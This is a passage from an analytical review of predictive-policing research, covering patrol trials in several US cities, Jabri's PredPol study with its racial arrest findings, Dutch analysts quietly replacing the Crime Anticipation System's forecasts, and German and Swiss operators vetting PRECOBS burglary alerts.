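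The design also made the forecasts less accurate. HunchLab had to flag three cells in every district and could not flag more in the busiest ones. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same places. In the control districts, the flagged cells still had an average prediction accuracy index between 8 and 25 on days with any crime. But when the researchers included the surrounding cells, the areas captured 14% of property crimes in about 7% of the territory, only about twice what random areas would capture, so the patrols had little crime to prevent.

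Philadelphia's police cars had no location devices, so observers rode along on 101 shifts and noted the car's main activity every 15 minutes. In the property crime phase, at least half of the observed cars were in the target areas for only about three and a half of the eight hours. Some crews made an arrest and could not return to patrol, and districts could not always replace a car that broke down. Officers also suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars.

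The observers rode only in the dedicated cars, so they could not measure how much attention officers gave the cells in districts that relied on roll call. The lack of a clear effect there might mean that extra attention does not deter property crime, or that officers gave the cells no extra attention.

### Forecasts without an agreed response

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested whether a forecast improves on an ordinary crime map. From June to December 2012, three districts sent overtime patrols to forecast cells, while three matched districts sent them to places where property crimes had recently clustered. RAND published its evaluation in 2014.

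The force's own analysts built the forecast, a logistic regression for cells 400 feet on a side. It used recent property crime, disorder calls, vandalism, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole. The maps showed a cell in orange if the model gave it a 40% to 60% chance of a property crime in the next month, and in red if the chance was higher. When the analysts checked the model against the second half of 2011, the orange and red cells contained 48% of property crimes. But only 25% of red cells had a crime in a given month, so the map ranked places usefully but greatly overstated the risk in each.

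Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what patrols should do in the flagged cells, but they never held these meetings. The project team had the police chief's support but no permission to tell district commanders how to use the forecasts. The two commands ran very different programmes.

In the two districts under the first command, officers worked in pairs and did not answer routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations, such as walking in the road where there was a pavement. They then checked these people's records and asked what they knew about local property crime. Officers arrested those with warrants or serious records and generally let the others go with a warning. The lieutenant and a crime analyst chose which cells to patrol each day, and the analyst chose alone when the lieutenant was unavailable. They considered the forecast, recent incidents and where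 patrols had just been.

The commander of the third district believed that the drug trade was behind its crime problems. Officers there patrolled alone, answered ordinary calls, questioned truants and asked residents about drug dealing. The analyst supplied the same kind of map but rarely helped choose where patrols went. In the other command, which used the same model, an analyst had considerable authority over patrols.

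Overtime worked on the programme also fell sharply during the trial. Officers in the three districts worked 1,316 hours in July, 410 in September and 351 in December. Illness, injuries and holidays reduced the number of available officers in the first command. In the second command, officers preferred other overtime work, partly because few of the cars available in summer had air conditioning.

Property crime fell by about 40 offences per forecast district and 24 per control district compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 was not statistically significant. RAND's evaluators offered three possible explanations: the trial had too few districts and crimes to detect an effect, the police had not carried out the programme properly, or the programme could not have worked even if they had.

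The second explanation has some support. Over the first four months, property crime was 35% lower in the first command's districts than in their control districts. The difference was statistically significant but did not last. The third district showed no significant change. But the evaluators found this pattern only after dividing the results by command and period, and only one command had used the more intensive approach. The extra hours, closer supervision or street stops might have reduced crime without the forecast. RAND researchers saw officers in that command look at new maps and say they already knew where the hot spots were. The officers attributed the programme's value to the patrols rather than the maps.

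*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) examines Chicago's first Strategic Subject List, for which police also had no settled response. The police department's 2013 pilot estimated who was most likely to become a homicide victim. It counted links between people who had been arrested together, including indirect links through one other person, because earlier research had found that homicide victims had often been arrested with other victims, according to slides for a National Academies workshop. The 426 people with the highest scores went on the list.

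The department gave the names to local commanders, who were meant to take preventive action. According to Upturn, an American research group, staff who ran the model had to turn the list into instructions for officers. Upturn thought the department was still working out how to use the list. In one early use, called custom notification, police told people that they were on it.

Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Fortune (2016) reported that those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of violence, but police were more likely to arrest them for gun violence. The pilot had no effect on the city's overall crime patterns. Because the two groups were similar, these results measure the effect of being on the list and do not show that the model had chosen the wrong people.

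John Hollywood, one of the three researchers, blamed the way police carried out the programme more than the idea of forecasting. He said that the list "just got lost" among other anti-crime initiatives until police needed to find suspects. He told ABC7 Chicago that a reviewer had said nobody should expect much from simply handing out a list of people at high risk. Police had used a forecast of who might be killed to find people to arrest after a crime, so the pilot provides little evidence of what would have happened if everyone on the list had received the same offer of help or protection.

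### Patrols that appeared to reduce crime

Police in Pittsburgh gave officers a simpler task and recorded how often they did it. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a crossover trial there, in which areas take turns receiving the treatment. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar levels of violent crime. They chose at random which half went first, then swapped the halves every week for a year from November 2017. Software flagged cells in both halves, but police saw only those in the half being treated that week.

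Each week, police received 36 cells, covering 0.5% of the city. Half were chronic hot spots, which the researchers identified by counting each cell's serious violent crimes over the past 12 months. The rest were temporary hot spots, where a neural network forecast a rise above the cell's usual level of crime. The temporary hot spots spread patrols over 9% of the city during the year, compared with 1.8% for the chronic ones.

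Officers were to spend 15 minutes per shift in each cell, or 45 minutes a day, when they had no calls or other duties. They could patrol on foot or by car. Under department policy, they were to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. They spent an average of 35.5 minutes a day in each cell, or 79% of the planned time. Treated cells received 12.9 patrols a week, and the hidden control cells received 1.9.

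The treated cells had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the control cells, a reduction of 25.3%, which implies about 71 crimes in treated cells and 95 in control cells. In a rough calculation that treats the crimes as independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The reported fall of 33.3% in temporary hot spots was only five crimes. Fitzpatrick and colleagues got stronger statistical results from a regression that used the number of patrols in each cell, and they found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring cells.

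In that regression, foot patrols were associated with less violent crime, but car patrols showed no benefit. But officers chose whether to walk or drive, so the trial did not randomly assign cells to foot or car patrol. The researchers found almost no correlation between how much patrol a cell received and its crime level in control weeks, so officers probably did not systematically prefer safer or more dangerous cells. Officers might still have walked more in quiet weeks, which would make foot patrols look more effective than they were.

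The 24 crimes were 1.6% of the city's serious violent crime that year. The researchers estimated that preventing them saved victims and society $3.4 million, while the patrols cost less than $300,000. If the fall in crime was real, a patrol programme can be worth its cost even when it barely changes the city's crime rate.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examined a city or county of more than a million people that used PredPol and asked to remain anonymous. Patrol officers received 24 flagged cells per district and were told to visit them between calls and to patrol as they normally would. In November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes that determined the daytime cells. PredPol kept calculating the old set of cells but no longer sent it to officers.

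This change let Jabri compare flagged cells that officers had been told to visit with similar cells that they had not. Jabri adjusted for lasting differences between cells, recent crime in each cell, changes in each district over time and which cells appeared on the new list. Flagging reduced serious property and violent crime by about 2.9 offences per 1,000 cells per shift. The average for flagged cells was 9.3, and Jabri describes the reduction as nearly 30%. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 5.8 offences. Crime also fell when Jabri included the surrounding cells, so there was no sign that it had simply moved there.

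Jabri also compared cells just above the cut-off for flagging with cells just below it, and found a larger fall in crime, of 64%. PredPol's risk scores were not available, so Jabri estimated them with a neural network and excluded cells that the network misclassified. Both methods indicate that crime fell, but their estimates of how much are very different.

The police did not record where their cars went. Jabri treated a rise in calls about gunfire from the flagged cells as evidence that officers had gone there, because officers might hear shots themselves or residents might be more willing to call with police nearby. The estimated rise was 0.58 calls per 1,000 cells, larger than the flagged cells' average of 0.49, which suggests that estimates of such rare events are uncertain. The rise in calls is weaker evidence of patrols than Pittsburgh's direct count.

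### Arrests in the flagged cells

Jabri also found that flagging reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime but did not reduce arrests of Black people in proportion. This difference was statistically significant when Jabri included the surrounding cells (p = 0.019) but not for the flagged cells alone (p = 0.085). Arrests for serious property crime showed no clear difference between the groups.

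Officers have more discretion over traffic stops than over most serious crimes, which victims usually report. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise in flagged cells, as did arrests of Black people in those incidents, though both increases were marginally significant. Arrests of white and Hispanic people did not clearly change. Jabri compared these changes with the number of arrests each group would have had without the flag, so the result does not simply reflect who lives or drives there. Police can widen a racial gap through their choices in a flagged cell, even when the software uses no data on race.

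The earlier evidence is less worrying. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and two others used a randomised trial and found no significant racial difference in arrest rates between treatment and control areas. Jabri points out that the trial compared whole districts, which could hide changes inside a few cells.

Instructions to officers may also matter. In Pittsburgh, where officers were told to avoid aggressive enforcement, police made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. The count excludes stops that ended without an arrest. The researchers called for further study of how such patrols affect relations with residents.

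### Forecasts compared with simpler maps

Trials in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh compared forecast-led patrols with usual policing. A marked car or foot patrol that prevents crime in a forecast cell might do just as well in a cell that an analyst picks from last year's crime map. A trial in Shreveport compared these two ways of choosing cells and found no clear advantage for the forecast, but its patrols differed too much between districts to settle the question.

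Before the Pittsburgh trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested ten forecasting methods on past data. A simple 12-month count of crimes in each cell was the most accurate for up to 3% of the city's area, about the most that police can usually patrol in such programmes. It beat several neural networks, and a basic self-exciting model was among the weakest methods. The Los Angeles and Kent contest lacked this kind of benchmark. An analyst with a spreadsheet could identify the chronic hot spots, which accounted for 19 of the 24 crimes that the Pittsburgh patrols appeared to prevent. The more complex model was useful mainly for spreading patrols to places that a yearly count would overlook.

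Reviews of hot spot policing cover many more trials than have been run on forecasting software. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a 2012 review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network, in which 80% of programmes reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder. Many of those programmes used far more officers than a force could spare indefinitely. In one, several officers patrolled on foot for 16 hours a day. Smaller efforts have had mixed results. Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that two hours of foot patrol per shift in Dayton, Ohio, did not significantly reduce violent crime, although the patrols in Pittsburgh were much shorter. The reviews support sending officers to places with a lot of crime, but do not show that software chooses those places better than a simple count of crimes does.

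### Records that separate the causes

Patrols can prevent the crimes predicted on a map, so researchers need to measure the map's hit rate in places where police did not act on it. Philadelphia's control districts, Pittsburgh's hidden cells and the old PredPol cells in Jabri's study were all such places.

Vehicle location data show which cells a car entered and how long it stayed. Researchers need these data for control areas too, because officers often visit known hot spots without prompting. The data cannot show whether officers watched the street or did paperwork, or where they patrolled on foot after parking. Patrol logs can fill some of these gaps if officers complete them reliably. The Los Angeles officers kept such logs. Philadelphia's observers also noted breaks, conversations with residents and incidents, but could cover only a sample of shifts.

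Records of stops, conversations and arrests show what officers did once they arrived. In Shreveport, officers filled in a card when they stopped someone they thought was acting suspiciously. They submitted 274 cards in July and 33 in December, so activity fell along with overtime hours. Most of the cards came from two of the three districts, so the programme's average does not describe any district well.

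Random assignment is still needed even with better records, because officers and commanders decide which cells receive the most time. Philadelphia's researchers therefore compared districts by their assigned group, whether or not officers followed the plan. This approach, called intention to treat, estimates what a force gains by adopting a programme, including any lapses in carrying it out, rather than what the patrols would achieve if officers carried them out fully.

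The National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport trial, summarised RAND's advice for future research. Both groups should use the same tactics and effort, so that only the map differs. Researchers should also check whether the forecast and the ordinary hot spot map send officers to different places. If the two maps flag mostly the same cells, even a perfectly run trial will show little about the forecast's value.

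## How Dutch analysts came to replace the forecasts they were asked to explain

Field trials seldom last long enough to show how analysts' use of a forecast changes with experience. The longest study of analysts working with crime forecasts is *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), which followed a department of Dutch intelligence officers, as police forces there call their analysts, for 31 months. The officers' job was to explain a computer's forecasts to local police managers. They began by copying out every forecast and ended by giving managers their own recommendations instead, without the managers knowing that the source had changed.

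### The station and the Crime Anticipation System

Lauren Waardenburg did the fieldwork between October 2016 and April 2019 and described it in her doctoral dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021). She spent 565 hours observing the intelligence officers at one police station in a large city, where the department had about 15 full-time staff. She sat beside them as they worked, did some of their tasks and eventually showed new colleagues how to use the software. She also attended 47 management meetings and 123 briefings, and interviewed 13 police managers, eight intelligence officers, seven data scientists and five patrol officers. The software had arrived in 2015, so her account of the earliest period relies partly on people's memories.

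The software was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the Dutch police used until they withdrew it in December 2025. Police data scientists had taken the idea from PredPol but built their own version to keep sensitive data inside the force and control which variables were included. For example, they left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

CAS divided the country into cells 125 metres on a side. For each cell, the data scientists took three years of history at two-week intervals, which gave 76 rows. Each row contained 47 predictive variables: 19 described the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households, and 28 described past crime, such as the number of days since the last burglary. The row also recorded whether a crime of the relevant type had happened in that two-week period. A logistic regression used these rows to estimate the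 probability of a crime in each cell. The map showed cells above a threshold in colour, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The process ran automatically every week.

The system covered common crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary and car theft. Its designer, Dick Willems, explained the choice in an article with Waardenburg and two others. According to Doeleman, Melchers and colleagues, in *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, police learn of drug deals mostly when a patrol happens to pass. A forecast built on such records would send patrols back to the places where they already go, so the police avoided forecasting such crimes as far as possible.

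The best accuracy figures come from *Predictive policing: lessen voor de toekomst* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017), a Police Academy evaluation of a trial in four other police teams. It reported that in Amsterdam, where the system originated, the top 3% of cells captured an average of 13.5% of burglaries, a prediction accuracy index of 4.5. Earlier analyses in Amsterdam had put the share at about 40%, but they also counted burglaries in the cells next to a flagged one. Counted that way, the evaluators' own average was 30.6%. Each cell has eight neighbours, so the enlarged area could cover as much as 27% of the city if the flagged cells were well spread out. They probably clustered, which would make the area smaller, but the looser figure is of little use for judging accuracy unless someone measures that area. The evaluators could not work out the hit rate for the four trial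 teams.

### Copying out every forecast

Before CAS, the people who became intelligence officers looked up crime numbers, suspects' details and family connections in police databases for colleagues. Nobody expected them to interpret what they found. One of them described the department as a shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses. In 2013 the police renamed the job and expanded its description to include interpreting data and adding context.

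The data scientists wanted intelligence officers to work out why a place was at risk. If CAS forecast burglaries in a neighbourhood with a drug problem, for instance, an officer might suggest that drug users were breaking into houses with poor locks. Police could then do something about the locks instead of just sending a car. The data scientists did not think the officers needed to understand the model to do this. One said that they did not have to interpret its parameters because "they just get the maps".

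The officers first worked as what Waardenburg calls messengers. Managers did not look at the map themselves and asked for a weekly summary. To make one, an officer had to select each of the week's 42 four-hour slots from a menu, once for each of four types of crime, which meant 168 selections. Whenever a coloured cell appeared, the officer typed the crime, day, time and neighbourhood into a document. One officer remembered that doing this properly took a day or two.

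The finished list had an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations, with no reasons given for any of them. The officers did not know what managers needed and were afraid of leaving out a forecast that might come true, so they included every forecast. They also assumed that managers probably knew what was behind the forecasts, but the managers did not, and they found the list too long to act on. One manager, whom Waardenburg calls Rudy, said that they quickly ignored forecasts that were too broad.

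At this stage the software determined almost everything on the list, and the list had little influence on the police. The data scientists were dissatisfied too. They had hoped intelligence officers would suggest their own ideas, and pressed them to add "qualitative" information to the numbers.

### Looking for reasons

The officers then tried to become interpreters, in Waardenburg's term. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why CAS had flagged a cell. One officer said that even the three most important variables would help. Another, Fred, said the right response depended on the reason. If CAS had flagged a place because of many past burglaries, he could recommend patrols. If the forecast came from population data that pointed to wealthy households, police should warn residents and advise them to improve their locks.

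The data scientists replied that the reasons for the model's forecasts were hard to display and that its calculations probably went beyond human reasoning. They sent the officers a list of all the variables, but the list did not show which ones had mattered in a particular cell.

The officers looked for explanations in police records instead. They wondered why CAS so often forecast burglaries in the morning, and found that many burglary reports gave a period rather than an exact time. A family that left home at 08:00 and returned at 18:00 could say only that the burglary had happened in between. The officers concluded that CAS used the start of the period, in this case 08:00, as the time of the burglary.

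This can change the forecast considerably. Counted by its start time, the family's burglary falls entirely in the slot from 08:00 to 12:00. If an analyst spreads it evenly over the ten hours, 40% of it falls in that slot, 40% between 12:00 and 16:00, and 20% after 16:00. When many victims leave for work at eight, start times make the morning look dangerous even if burglars come in the afternoon. The officers had found a real weakness, although spreading burglaries evenly is only an assumption too, since nobody knows the true hour. When they suggested another method, the data scientists answered that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method" for calculating the times.

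In a second dispute, an intelligence officer emailed the data scientists that CAS was forecasting thefts from cars in areas where cars were not allowed. The lead data scientist replied that "it really was a parking area". Both may have been partly right, because a cell 125 metres wide can contain a pedestrian street and the entrance to a car park. Checking the cell's crime reports or visiting it could have settled the question. But the data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers only about twice a year and thought they could develop forecasts at a distance from daily police work. The officers decided that the data scientists did not understand policing.

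The analysts had more success with their police colleagues. They printed out forecasts and asked patrol officers what kinds of houses, locks, parking and street lighting the area had. When they offered managers several versions of the weekly document, the managers chose the shortest. "Give us as little as possible," one officer remembered them saying. Managers also wanted names, and said that forecasts would begin to make sense if the intelligence officers "dared to add suspects".

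The intelligence officers therefore cut the 28 time slots to five and the 56 locations to two. They added details such as a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners, a concentration of student housing or outdated locks, and sometimes a person who had been active in the area before. These explanations were plausible, but the officers did not know whether they were related to why the model had flagged the cell.

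The officers largely decided where police would look by cutting 56 locations to two, even though every location still came from CAS. Some of their rules probably made the list less accurate, such as deleting burglary forecasts if there had been no burglary the week before. In Los Angeles and Kent, analysts who concentrated on recent crimes did worse than a model that used a year of data and mostly flagged places with lasting problems.

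The officers also selected locations to hold patrol officers' interest. In November 2017, two of them had to choose between two hot spots that CAS flagged regularly and two that had never appeared before. They picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the usual places. This may have been sensible if bored patrol officers would otherwise have ignored the slide, but the next burglary was probably more likely to happen in a place that CAS flagged every week.

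Managers liked the new version. They invited the intelligence officers to regular management meetings and gave them about 20 minutes at the start to present their advice.

### Replacing the forecasts

As the officers became more confident, the head of their department suggested that they did not need to explain CAS and should rely on their own expertise. "Human intelligence is by definition smarter than algorithmic systems," he said. The officers asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool in which they could store police reports, label them and search for patterns. The tool estimated when crimes happened by taking a weighted average of the periods in past reports, which dealt with the problem the officers had raised with the data scientists. It only described past crime, so the officers made the forecast themselves when they decided that a pattern would continue.

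Waardenburg calls this final role that of a curator. Officers identified a problem from their own data and looked at CAS afterwards to see whether it agreed. One example in her field notes shows how far apart the two sources could be:

| Type of crime | Times from CAS | Times from the officers' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Home burglary | Monday and Thursday 12:00–16:00; Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Tuesday 13:00–14:00; Thursday 11:00–12:00 and 17:00–18:00; Sunday 00:00–01:00 |
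| Car theft | Tuesday to Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Monday 08:00–11:00; Tuesday 14:00–15:00; Wednesday 00:00–02:00, 14:00–15:00, 17:00–18:00 and 20:00–22:00 |
| Public nuisance | Saturday and Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Thursday and Friday 22:00–00:00 |

The tool picked out 18 hours, and CAS had flagged only three of them for the same crime. About two would have matched by chance. A manager who followed the tool would have sent officers out at quite different times from one who followed CAS. Waardenburg does not report how well either set of hours matched the crimes that followed, so the replacement may have improved the advice or made it worse.

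By the end, the officers presented their advice on a single slide without naming a source. On one slide, they recommended testing road users for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights because of disorderly behaviour. This advice covered where and when police should act and also what they should do, which CAS could not provide.

The department deliberately kept the change from managers. Its head told the officers, "We should keep these choices away from police management," because managers needed a clear recommendation, not an account of the tools behind it. The managers had encouraged this by looking at their phones during explanations and usually allocating officers as the slide advised. Yet they continued to credit the software, and explained in one email that they were placing a specialised team in an area for two weeks because of the burglary forecasts. The data scientists also believed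 that the intelligence officers were still making CAS meaningful to the police.

CAS's designers never meant its forecasts to be binding. Doeleman and colleagues wrote that the police team decides what officers do, and that a forecast is one source of information among several. Analysts are therefore free to reject a forecast. But if they replace it without telling managers and data scientists, the managers cannot judge how much to trust what they receive, and the data scientists have no reason to find out why analysts stopped using the model.

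### What patrol officers thought they were following

*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, focuses more on patrol officers. It draws on 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews from the first 23 months. By then, an intelligence officer met the police commander every morning before the briefing to go through the crimes, places and times to emphasise.

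Some of the influence the intelligence officers gained had belonged to neighbourhood officers, who used to draw up the to-do lists for patrols in their own areas. Once the station had CAS, colleagues began to see these lists as messy and idiosyncratic, and managers took over the task, relying mainly on the intelligence officers for information. One patrol officer said that a neighbourhood officer was subjective and had "his own agenda", whereas data might show a different crime in another part of town.

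The number of variables in CAS impressed patrol officers. One said, "That machine must really be a monster!" Several thought they were not clever enough to question it. At a briefing in June 2018, a slide listed a man as a possible suspect for public nuisance. Some officers knew him as a much more serious offender and thought it ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link.

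An intelligence officer had found the man in a police database and added his name by hand. CAS held no data on individuals, so it could not have supplied the name. The patrol officers had local knowledge directly relevant to the choice, but they deferred to a colleague's judgement that looked like part of the forecast. Waardenburg and colleagues concluded that the intelligence officers' work had strengthened belief in the algorithm while making its output more dependent on human judgement.

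The later article sharpens this contrast by reporting that the officers eventually set the forecasts aside. The 2018 paper still describes them as selecting and interpreting what CAS produced. The officers may have gone further in the last eight months of the fieldwork, or the researchers may have come to see the same behaviour differently. Either way, the two publications share most of their observations, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. The 2018 paper is also based on what some patrol officers said and did at the station, and gives little evidence of how closely they followed the advice on the street.

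### The award for a fall in burglary

While the intelligence officers were learning to tailor the forecasts, the station won a national award, Harm Alarm, for the largest reduction in burglaries, which had fallen by 47% in a year. In internal messages, managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm and its new ways of gathering and analysing data.

The award is weak evidence for that, because it went to the station with the biggest fall, and some station will always have the biggest fall even if nobody does anything new. If each of the 168 stations in the Netherlands at the time averaged 100 burglaries a year and only chance made the totals vary, the station with the largest drop would typically record about 30% fewer burglaries than the year before. A busy city station would have more burglaries, and its total would vary less in percentage terms, so chance alone probably does not explain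 a fall of 47%. But a station is also more likely to win after an unusually bad year, because its figures are likely to return to normal.

Crime was falling for other reasons too. Waardenburg suggests that some offenders may have moved from burglary to cybercrime. Doeleman and colleagues mention that nearly all categories of serious crime were declining in central Utrecht in early 2018. To estimate the effect of CAS, researchers would have needed similar stations without it, as well as records of where patrols went.

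Even if the new way of working reduced burglary, that would not show that the forecasts were good, because the intelligence officers were by then deleting nearly all the forecast locations and adding suspects and local details. Any reduction might have come from the two locations they kept, the names they added, or the managers' new attention to burglary. Mali and colleagues planned to compare burglary figures in their four trial teams with those of a year earlier, and warned that it would be risky to credit the software with any improvement, since other causes could be involved.

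### Whether other stations did the same

Waardenburg observed one department closely, and its head openly encouraged staff to trust their own judgement. A department with a different head might have kept using CAS. But she also attended 14 regional and national meetings of intelligence officers, and near the end of the fieldwork the participants agreed that they needed to replace forecasts. This suggests that the idea had spread beyond the department she observed, though it does not show how often they replaced forecasts in practice.

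The Police Academy evaluation covered teams in Enschede, Groningen, The Hague and Hoorn from October 2015 to the end of January 2016 and drew on 22 interviews. In most of the teams, analysts matched the forecasts with earlier burglaries in the same areas and listed the addresses, times, methods and stolen goods. They described past crime there but did not explain why the risk was high. The Hoorn team relied entirely on what neighbourhood officers knew, but gathering this took so long that the team could add it only to forecasts for six weeks ahead.

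Analysts in these teams admitted that they distrusted the forecasts, although they found them unsurprising. Mali and colleagues saw the analysts' searches through old records as attempts to confirm the CAS forecasts. The analysts did not search less often as the trial went on, perhaps because it was too short for trust to develop. So the early part of Waardenburg's account, with its long descriptions and missing explanations, probably applies to other Dutch stations. The evaluation found no team that had replaced the forecasts, but it lasted less than four months, and the officers in Waardenburg's study took much longer to replace theirs.

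The analysts preferred their own judgement, but Mali and colleagues doubted in their evaluation that it deserved more trust than the model. An analyst who plans patrols from past crimes is also making a forecast, only without stating the rules. Reinder Doeleman, head of the Amsterdam police department that developed CAS, had commissioned the evaluation.

### Was the model too opaque to explain?

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* argues that the officers replaced the forecasts because machine learning is opaque. In its account, they could learn what managers needed but never how the model reached its forecasts, so they eventually stopped trying to translate them. Waardenburg writes that with so much data and so many forecasts, even the data scientists could not follow the model's reasoning in practice.

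This claim is surprising because a logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each variable to get the logarithm of the odds. For any flagged cell, a data scientist can calculate each contribution and compare it with the one for an average cell. Suppose recent burglaries add 1.1, house prices add 0.2 and one-parent households add 0.1. These contributions multiply the odds of a burglary by about 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1. With this list of three variables, which his colleague had asked for, Fred would know that the forecast rested mainly on recent burglaries and could recommend patrols.

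Such a list has limits, because several of the crime variables overlap, so the model may split the weight between them rather arbitrarily, and because a variable that predicts burglary need not cause it. But the officers were asking why a cell was on the map, and the formula can show that. According to the evaluation, past crime largely determined the forecasts in the four trial teams and the other variables hardly mattered, so the explanation for many cells might have been that burglars had been there recently.

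The officers found the model opaque, and nobody gave them a way to see how it worked. But Waardenburg acknowledges that CAS was a relatively simple learning algorithm, so her evidence is also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that the data scientists did not build the display the officers wanted. The data scientists may have thought it impossible, misleading, or not worth the effort for colleagues they seldom met.

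Other pressures pushed the officers to replace the forecasts. Managers wanted short advice with suspects and actions, which CAS could not supply however transparent it was. The data scientists refused to correct what looked like errors, which gave the officers reason to doubt the forecasts themselves. Making their own recommendations also earned the officers a place in management meetings, a large step up for a department that others had regarded as a refuge for the unfit. Mali and colleagues found that analysts in the trial teams also had limited software for analysis, needed permission or help to do more, and got little appreciation for it.

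Opacity would be a weaker explanation if officers who could see the main reasons for each forecast replaced it just as often. A trial could test this by showing some stations the three factors that contributed most to each flagged cell's forecast and others only the map. The explanation would also be weaker if analysts discarded simple maps whose workings they understood. In Shreveport, the force's analysts had built the regression themselves, yet the people choosing where to patrol still mixed its forecasts with recent incidents. They kept using the map, so the example shows only that analysts may edit a forecast they can explain.

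Later changes to CAS could have provided another test of whether analysts replaced its forecasts mainly because the software was opaque. By June 2024, the model no longer used population data, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the software's entry in the government's Algorithm Register. It relied on the number of crimes in and around a cell over 12 weeks and the number of known suspects living nearby. If intelligence officers kept replacing the forecasts from this simpler version, opacity was probably not their main reason. The entry states that staff combined the output with other police information into a recommendation, which could describe a station that followed the forecasts closely or one that ignored them.

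At least one department seems to have kept using CAS throughout Waardenburg's fieldwork. In Utrecht in 2018, analysts regularly checked its forecasts of thefts from cars, which pointed more and more often to a single parking garage. They also learned that the thieves probably drove a small, light grey car. In November, two patrol officers saw such a car leaving the garage, chased it and arrested two men. Doeleman and colleagues chose this case to illustrate good use of the system, and the description of the car may have mattered more than the forecast. Still, the Utrecht analysts found the same model useful for months, with no more insight into how it worked, as far as the account shows.

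## Fieldwork with analysts and data scientists in other police forces

The Dutch intelligence officers could replace the software's forecasts because managers relied on them for advice and nobody compared that advice with the original map. Analysts in other forces had narrower jobs, were supervised more closely, or never had a forecast to replace.

### Checking burglary alerts in Germany and Switzerland

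Between 2016 and 2019, Egbert and Leese studied 11 police forces, seven German and four Swiss. They conducted 62 interviews and watched analysts use forecasting software. At some point in those years, six of the forces used PRECOBS, a German program that forecasts home burglaries.

PRECOBS is based on the assumption that a professional burglar who finds a profitable neighbourhood will strike there again within days. It compares each new burglary with a set of trigger criteria, using details such as the burglar's method, the stolen goods and the type of housing. It also checks for anti-triggers, details that make a second burglary less likely. If a burglary meets the criteria, the program issues an alert for the surrounding area, usually for five to seven days.

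In all 11 forces, a person had to approve each forecast before it went out to patrols. A PRECOBS operator loaded the latest burglary records, ran the program and opened each alert. The program marked missing information in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta. The operator then checked for errors in the program's interpretation and for relevant facts missing from its data. One force supplied a checklist for this. It covered whether the burglar had entered the living area or only a basement or garage, how recent the burglary was, what time of day it happened, whether it could have been an inside job, whether anyone had seen the offender, and whether police might already have made an arrest. If the operator accepted the alert, they wrote a short memo with a map and emailed it to the central planning unit.

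Operators rejected alerts when the circumstances of a burglary did not suggest a professional burglar. One explained that if only a PlayStation was stolen, the burglary probably came from a personal dispute or involved drugs. Another recalled people taking back televisions after a break-up. An intruder in a flat that had been empty for four weeks might have wanted somewhere to sleep. The police database recorded all of these as burglaries.

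Operators sometimes treated the same fact differently. One held back alerts if a witness had described the burglar, because the burglar would probably now avoid the neighbourhood. An operator elsewhere sometimes accepted such alerts if police knew of a series of burglaries nearby. The official guidance was stricter, telling operators to reject an alert only when they knew something that clearly contradicted it, such as an arrest not yet entered in the database. But senior officers encouraged operators to trust their own judgement. Some forces accepted about half of their alerts and others up to 80%.

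These rates do not show whether the checks improved the forecasts. Suppose a week's alerts cover 2% of a city and contain 10% of its burglaries, which gives a prediction accuracy index of 5. An operator rejects half of them, and the rest cover 1% of the city and contain 7% of its burglaries. The index rises to 7 because the remaining areas have more burglaries for their size, but the hit rate falls from 10% to 7%. Rejecting half the alerts at random would leave about 5% of burglaries and an index of 5. A force can therefore judge its operators only if it also counts the burglaries that follow rejected alerts. Even then, patrols may have prevented some burglaries in the areas that operators accepted.

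The PRECOBS operator starts with a forecast and decides whether to release it. In open-ended crime analysis, by contrast, an analyst looks for patterns across many kinds of data, works out what they mean and recommends a response. The operator can remove false alarms by rejecting alerts, but cannot find a missed burglary series this way. Some operators did act on their own expectations. One said that after two or three burglaries in a row in a wealthy neighbourhood, they expected more, whether or not the program classed those burglaries as near repeats.

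Egbert and Leese describe the analyst's new role as a mixture of supervisor, researcher and quality controller. Operators typically took a two-day course from the vendor. In principle, a layperson could run the program and check the data, but the researchers thought that understanding the story behind a burglary took experience. The forces disagreed on what background an operator needed.

Operators also worried about blame. If they rejected an alert and a burglary followed, they might have to justify the decision, so some thought it safer to accept doubtful alerts. They often had trouble explaining their doubts and spoke of a "gut feeling", which is hard to defend against a calculation. One force required operators to discuss every alert with a colleague before deciding. The checklist also helped by giving operators specific reasons to cite.

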